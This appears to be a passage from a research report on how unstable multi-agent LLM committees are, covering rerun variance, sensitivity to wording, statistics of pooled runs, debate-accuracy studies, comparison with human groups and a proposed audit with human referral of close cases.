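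The researchers would repeat this with several sizes of change and compare each altered run with the original in every later round. If the change initially moves the committee's average by 0.005 or 0.020, the accounts make different predictions for the distance ten rounds later:

| Effect of the discussion | Starting gap 0.005 | Starting gap 0.020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential amplification, λ = 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
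| No amplification or attenuation | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Attenuation, λ = −0.1 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| A sudden split at a changed word | 0 or about 0.1 | 0 or about 0.1, but less often 0 |

The last row uses an invented distance of 0.1 to represent a case that the smooth equations leave out. A larger change may be more likely to alter a token, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found with displacements inside the model. But once a token has changed, the size of the original difference may no longer matter. The average gap would then jump from almost nothing to a typical value in one step, and a growth rate would be a poor description of that jump.

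Even when runs can be replayed exactly, the gap between two runs could follow any of several growth curves. Once their transcripts differ, the agents in each run read different text, and near-ties between tokens may be resolved differently. These choices are fully determined, but they can act like fresh noise and make the gap grow roughly as the square root of time. Researchers should therefore fit several curves, including a constant gap, square-root growth, linear growth, and exponential growth that levels off, and check which best predicts the distances in scenarios left out of the fit. Exponential growth would be the best explanation if small gaps took the same number of rounds to double whatever their starting size, until they approached the limits of the preference scale.

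The continued discussions in the token experiment come closest to this design, but Shimao and Khern-am-nuai published the accumulated distances instead of the distance in each round. Plotting each round's distance for the 15 low-margin discussions would give a first indication of the curve's shape.

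## Whether the sensitivity makes committee decisions unreliable

Suppose a health ministry asks the five-agent committee to choose a financing system, and it recommends single-payer insurance. An official replaces "must choose" with "has to select" in the brief and runs the committee again, and this time it recommends the public option. Each run produced 100 messages of plausible argument, and nothing relevant changed between the runs.

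### Why a changed recommendation is a problem

Both versions of the brief contain the same facts, so the arguments for single-payer were equally good in both runs and cannot explain why the committee chose it only once. The first transcript may still contain sound reasons for single-payer, but it is weak evidence that single-payer is better than the public option, because the second transcript supports the opposite conclusion.

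Shimao and colleagues conclude that it is unsafe to treat one transcript as representative of a committee. A run can look coherent and well reasoned even though a slightly different brief would have reversed the decision, and a reader cannot tell this from that run alone. They argue that an auditor must also examine how the committee responds to similar inputs.

Someone who controls the wording could exploit this sensitivity. If an option wins on a quarter of all wordings, an official who tries ten of them has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one transcript that recommends it, and can then show colleagues only that one. The problem is more serious when a committee decides individual cases. If it assessed benefit claims, two people in identical circumstances could get different outcomes because they worded their claims differently.

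### Balanced options, close cases and stable errors

Defenders of committees can reply that the policy scenarios have no agreed answer. If two financing systems are about equally good, choosing either does little harm on average, and a ministry might reasonably draw lots. But the ministry would then know the choice was random, while readers of a committee's transcript could take the outcome for a reasoned choice. The choice also still matters to the people affected, because two systems with equal total benefits may benefit different people.

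They can also reply that small changes should flip close cases. Any procedure that has to pick one option must have a point at which a tiny change alters the choice, so sensitivity is a fault only if it extends to clear cases. Evidence from single models is mixed. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models label conditions as either checkable by software or needing judgement. When the question template changed, Claude Opus changed its label on 33 per cent of borderline conditions and 5 per cent of clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44 and 7 per cent. Claude Sonnet showed this contrast when the questions were paraphrased, but not when the template changed.

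*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when an AI agent should ask before acting, suggests otherwise. Ten models responded to each scenario five times. They made the same decision all five times in 80.7 per cent of cases where human annotators had split two to one, and in 78.2 per cent of cases where the annotators had agreed. A model can evidently be consistent on a question that divides people, and it may waver on one they find easy. Flips on cases that are close for a model are therefore reassuring only if competent people would also find those cases close.

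A third reply is that stability is a poor goal because a committee can be consistently wrong. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) notes that a confidently wrong agent can repeat its answer as reliably as a correct one. In *The Cost of Consensus*, after Qwen2.5-7B agents debated hard multiple-choice questions, an average of 90.1 per cent of the agents gave the same answer, but the group's answer was right 60.7 per cent of the time.

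This shows that stability is not enough for reliability, but instability still limits how reliable a committee can be. When a question has one right answer, a committee cannot be right more often than it gives its most common answer. If that answer appears in 40 per cent of runs, the committee is wrong in at least 60 per cent of them.

### What the decision shares reveal

How much a single run is worth depends on how the committee's decisions would be distributed over many runs. Suppose it would choose single-payer in 40 per cent of runs, the public option in 35 per cent and multi-payer in 25 per cent. The chance that two independent runs agree is

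0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345.

Three equally likely options would give 0.333, so one run is almost no help in predicting the next.

Showing that single-payer really leads the public option takes far more runs than anyone would normally pay for. If the two shares are p₁ and p₂, the observed lead has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors at the 95 per cent level. The expected lead reaches that size when the number of runs is

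n = 1.96² × [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With shares of 0.40 and 0.35, n is about 1,150 runs, or 115,000 agent messages at 100 per run. Even with that many runs, the observed lead would be too small about half the time, because chance can make it smaller than expected. An 80 per cent chance of a large enough lead requires about 2,350 runs.

A committee with shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent is much easier to judge:

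| | 40, 35 and 25% | 90, 5 and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fragility | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chance that two runs agree | 34.5% | 81.5% |
| Chance that five runs all agree | 1.6% | 59.0% |
| Runs needed to show which option leads | about 1,150 | usually 10 or fewer |

For the second committee, nine runs in ten give the most common decision. If the stakes are high, one run in ten with a different decision may be too many.

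### When pooling runs helps

One remedy is to run the committee several times and take the most common decision. If the committee picks its three options in 90, 5 and 5 per cent of runs, the leading option wins at least three of five runs 99 per cent of the time, so pooling five runs almost removes the instability.

If single-payer wins 40 per cent of runs and the other two options win 35 and 25 per cent, single-payer will be the sole leader in a pool of 20 runs only about half the time. Pooling 100 runs raises this to roughly 70 per cent. A ministry could keep adding runs until the result was nearly certain to repeat, but single-payer would still win only about 40 per cent of them. Announcing only that the committee had chosen single-payer would hide the fact that most runs ended with a different choice.

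Pooling runs also cannot correct an error that they share. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 independent runs is right about 98 per cent of the time if each run has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance.

The runs must also differ in the factor whose effect is to be averaged out. Pooling reruns of one wording averages out server noise but not the effect of the wording, and under exact replay the reruns would be identical. Pooling across wordings helps with input sensitivity, but the result then depends on which wordings are included.

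### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Researchers can test whether discussion improves decisions by using questions with known answers. In all six combinations of model and test in *The Cost of Consensus*, groups of ten agents were less accurate when they debated than when each agent revised its answer alone. The gap was almost 28 percentage points for Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic and ranged from 1.7 to 6.0 points in the other five combinations. The two gaps for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. On 1,017 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 58.8 per cent when debating and 61.0 per cent when revising alone. They scored 63.2 per cent when shown solutions to unrelated problems instead of other agents' answers.

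Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) report more favourable results in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions, then debate for three rounds. They call it a collapse when a correct initial majority ends up wrong, and a correction when the reverse happens. The 6,525 debates between locally run models produced 251 collapses and 804 corrections, raising accuracy over the initial vote by about 8.5 percentage points.

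Much of that gain may come from giving agents another chance to consider their answers. When Li and colleagues compared debate with private revision in 12 settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate if tied votes counted as wrong. When ties instead earned the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Three agents that cannot read one another's answers often stay split, so the scoring of ties can decide which method looks better. *The Cost of Consensus* used ten agents and broke ties by their stated confidence, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

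*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger failure. Five small models each drafted an answer to each of 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best draft. In the most elaborate alternative, agents defended the drafts in a structured debate before GPT-4o chose a winner. The baseline had a win rate of 82.5 per cent and the debate 13.8 per cent, with two simpler methods accounting for the rest.

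However, Kaushal and Singh's study is weak evidence about accuracy. GPT-4o also scored the results, and the baseline answers were the ones it had already preferred in a direct comparison, so the scoring favoured them. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in only 68.4 per cent of comparisons. The questions had reference answers, but Kaushal and Singh report win rates instead of the share of correct answers.

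Debate usually beats a single first attempt in these studies, but it does only slightly better than private reconsideration, no better, or worse. None of the three studies reworded its questions, so they do not show whether committees that are sensitive to wording are also less accurate.

### Why average accuracy can look steady

Debate accuracy in *The Cost of Consensus* hardly varied between runs. On the 1,017 arithmetic problems, the three runs of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2, 58.7 and 59.4 per cent. Individual debates could still have ended differently from run to run, because errors on different questions cancel out in the overall score.

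If q(i) is the chance that the group answers question i correctly, and the N questions vary independently, the variance of its accuracy between runs is

Σ q(i)(1 − q(i)) / N².

Suppose the answers to 100 of the 1,017 questions are coin tosses and the others always come out the same. The standard deviation of the overall score is then √(100 × 0.25)/1,017, or 0.5 percentage points, the same as that of the three published scores. So about a tenth of the answers could have been coin tosses even though the average was this steady. Random changes cancelled out less on samples of 100 questions, where Qwen's accuracy in debate on the multiple-choice test ranged from 54 to 65 per cent.

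Li and colleagues show the same cancellation within debates. Three copies of GLM-4.6 answered 200 questions, with these results:

| | Final majority correct | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial majority correct | 146 | 6 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent, but 11 groups changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a similar pattern when it paraphrased questions for single models. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 per cent and never by more than 7.3 per cent, while correct answers gained on some questions offset those lost on others.

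An average measure of stability can mislead in the same way, by hiding the few questions on which a model is unstable. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two research papers, 30 times per question. Its overall stability was 92.3 per cent, but its answers to 11 of the 16 questions never varied. All 37 deviating responses were to the other five questions, where they made up about a quarter of the responses. On several questions, the model alternated between the expert consensus and the view of the one expert who disagreed.

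### How predictable human groups are

Human groups can also reach different outcomes from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight "worlds" that developed separately, and they also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

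The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, which resembles the average distance between trajectories that Shimao and colleagues use. The eight worlds differed more from one another than did groups of visitors who had chosen independently, and the difference grew when the website ranked songs by downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for songs in between.

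Salganik and colleagues included visitors who chose independently, a baseline that most committee experiments lack. Their result supports the idea that seeing other people's choices can make a group's outcome less predictable, and it suggests that close options should be the most affected. The analogy to committees is limited because visitors saw download counts instead of arguments, and each could choose several songs without having to agree on a joint decision.

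Demanding that an AI committee never change its recommendation would be unfair, because human committees do not meet that standard. Shimao and colleagues note that human collective judgements depend on framing, membership and institutional rules. A fair comparison would give the same brief, in several wordings, to independent panels of health economists and to several runs of the AI committee. If the panels also split 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the AI committee's instability would reflect a hard question, but if nine panels in ten chose single-payer, the instability would be a defect.

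There is still reason to test an AI committee more than a human panel. Nobody can rerun a human panel's discussion because its members remember the first one, but an AI committee starts afresh each time, and 20 runs may cost little. The operator can therefore measure the instability before anyone relies on a decision. One committee design may also handle thousands of cases, more than any single human panel could, and any dependence on wording would recur across them.

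### What an audit would contain

An audit should separate rerun instability from input sensitivity. For the health-financing brief, the auditor could prepare 20 wordings, have people check that they mean the same thing, and run the committee five times on each. Suppose single-payer wins half of the 100 runs. If nearly every wording produces a mixture of decisions, the committee is unstable even when the wording stays the same. If half the wordings always lead to single-payer and the others never do, the decision depends on the wording. The overall share is the same in both cases, so the auditor should also publish the share for each wording. Under exact replay, one run per wording is enough.

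The same audit should include a single agent and a matched group of isolated agents as baselines. If the committee is neither steadier nor more accurate than these baselines, its extra computation is hard to justify. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated revision in *The Cost of Consensus*.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should also set a rule for referring close cases to people. Suppose the committee's decision stands only if one option wins on at least 16 of 20 wordings. A committee that chooses its leading option 90 per cent of the time would pass this test 96 per cent of the time. One that does so 70 per cent of the time would pass 24 per cent of the time, and one that does so 40 per cent of the time would almost never pass. These figures treat the wordings as independent. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* similarly proposes directing human review to cases where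 repeated runs have not converged, but warns that converged runs still need a separate check for correctness.

People who receive a referred case should see the decision shares and the best arguments for each leading option. If they see only one transcript, they may adopt its conclusion, and the wording of the brief would then influence the outcome again.

Ye and colleagues propose a formal version of such an audit, the Social Simulation Audit Card. They designed it for researchers who draw conclusions from simulated societies, but most of it carries over to committees. It has five steps:

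1. State the claim and what must remain true for it to survive.
2. List what could be varied, and separate conditions that matter to the claim from details that should not.
3. Choose the variations, the number of runs and the tolerance before looking at results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of every effect.
5. Limit the claim to what the results support.

The audit ends in one of four verdicts. A claim is "robust" if it holds under every tested variation, "scope-limited" if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, "implementation-sensitive" if an irrelevant detail changes it, and "inconclusive" if the evidence is too limited or imprecise. If a committee switches from single-payer to the public option when the fiscal cap is halved, the verdict might be "scope-limited". If the wording "has to select" produces the same switch, the verdict should be "implementation-sensitive".

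Their examples show why the tolerance matters. They judged a claim about stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be implementation-sensitive because the format of the agents' personas changed the result so much. Their test of whether an echo chamber had formed in a simulated social network was inconclusive. Several variations changed the measured strength of the pattern, but the researchers had no criterion for when an echo chamber was present. A ministry that did not define an acceptable level of fragility in advance would have the same problem.

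### Where committees are used and which models researchers have tested

Shimao and colleagues say that developers increasingly deploy committees, and they cite software for building them, but they name no institution that lets a committee decide policy. A well-documented use in 2026 is grading other AI systems. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on whether an answer meets each requirement. The three models vote independently, without deliberating. The published rates of disagreement between pairs of judges imply that about 24 per cent of the verdicts were decided two to one, so the result would have been reversed if either judge in the majority had changed its vote.

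In other fields, committees that discuss are closer to research than to routine use. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) examines their use in managing healthcare operations. It compares deliberation with a sensible baseline for any such proposal, a formula that averages the agents' preferences and needs no further model calls. Ye and colleagues also describe many-agent simulations that researchers use to inform policy and public health, where instability could affect a decision indirectly.

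The five-agent policy experiments mostly used models that were small or already old in 2026, such as Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. Only the mixed committees included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. No published study appears to have repeated the 20-round policy experiment with a committee of only the strongest current models.

Newer models tested individually can still give different results when rerun. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers, three times each, at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly repeatable, with an agreement score of 0.998 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. If models differ this much in repeatability when they serve on a committee, the committee's stability will depend partly on which company's model the developer chooses.

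Newer models may also be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Li and colleagues recorded one collapse in 200 debates for each of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 86 in about 2,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. When gpt-oss-20b agents switched from low to medium reasoning effort, the share of correct majorities that collapsed fell from 3.1 to 2.2 per cent, but the share of wrong majorities that debate corrected also fell, from 16.0 to 12.2 per cent. However, *The Cost of Consensus* found that agents based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the most common answer 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version.

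These studies used questions with one correct answer, where a stronger model has a good reason to keep its position. A deliberately balanced policy question provides no such reason, so a stronger model's choice might not be more stable. Testing this on commercial models would require many reruns of every wording, because repeating a run may not reproduce its output exactly. Researchers could start with a recent open-weight model on their own hardware, using the same 12 scenarios and 20 variants of each.
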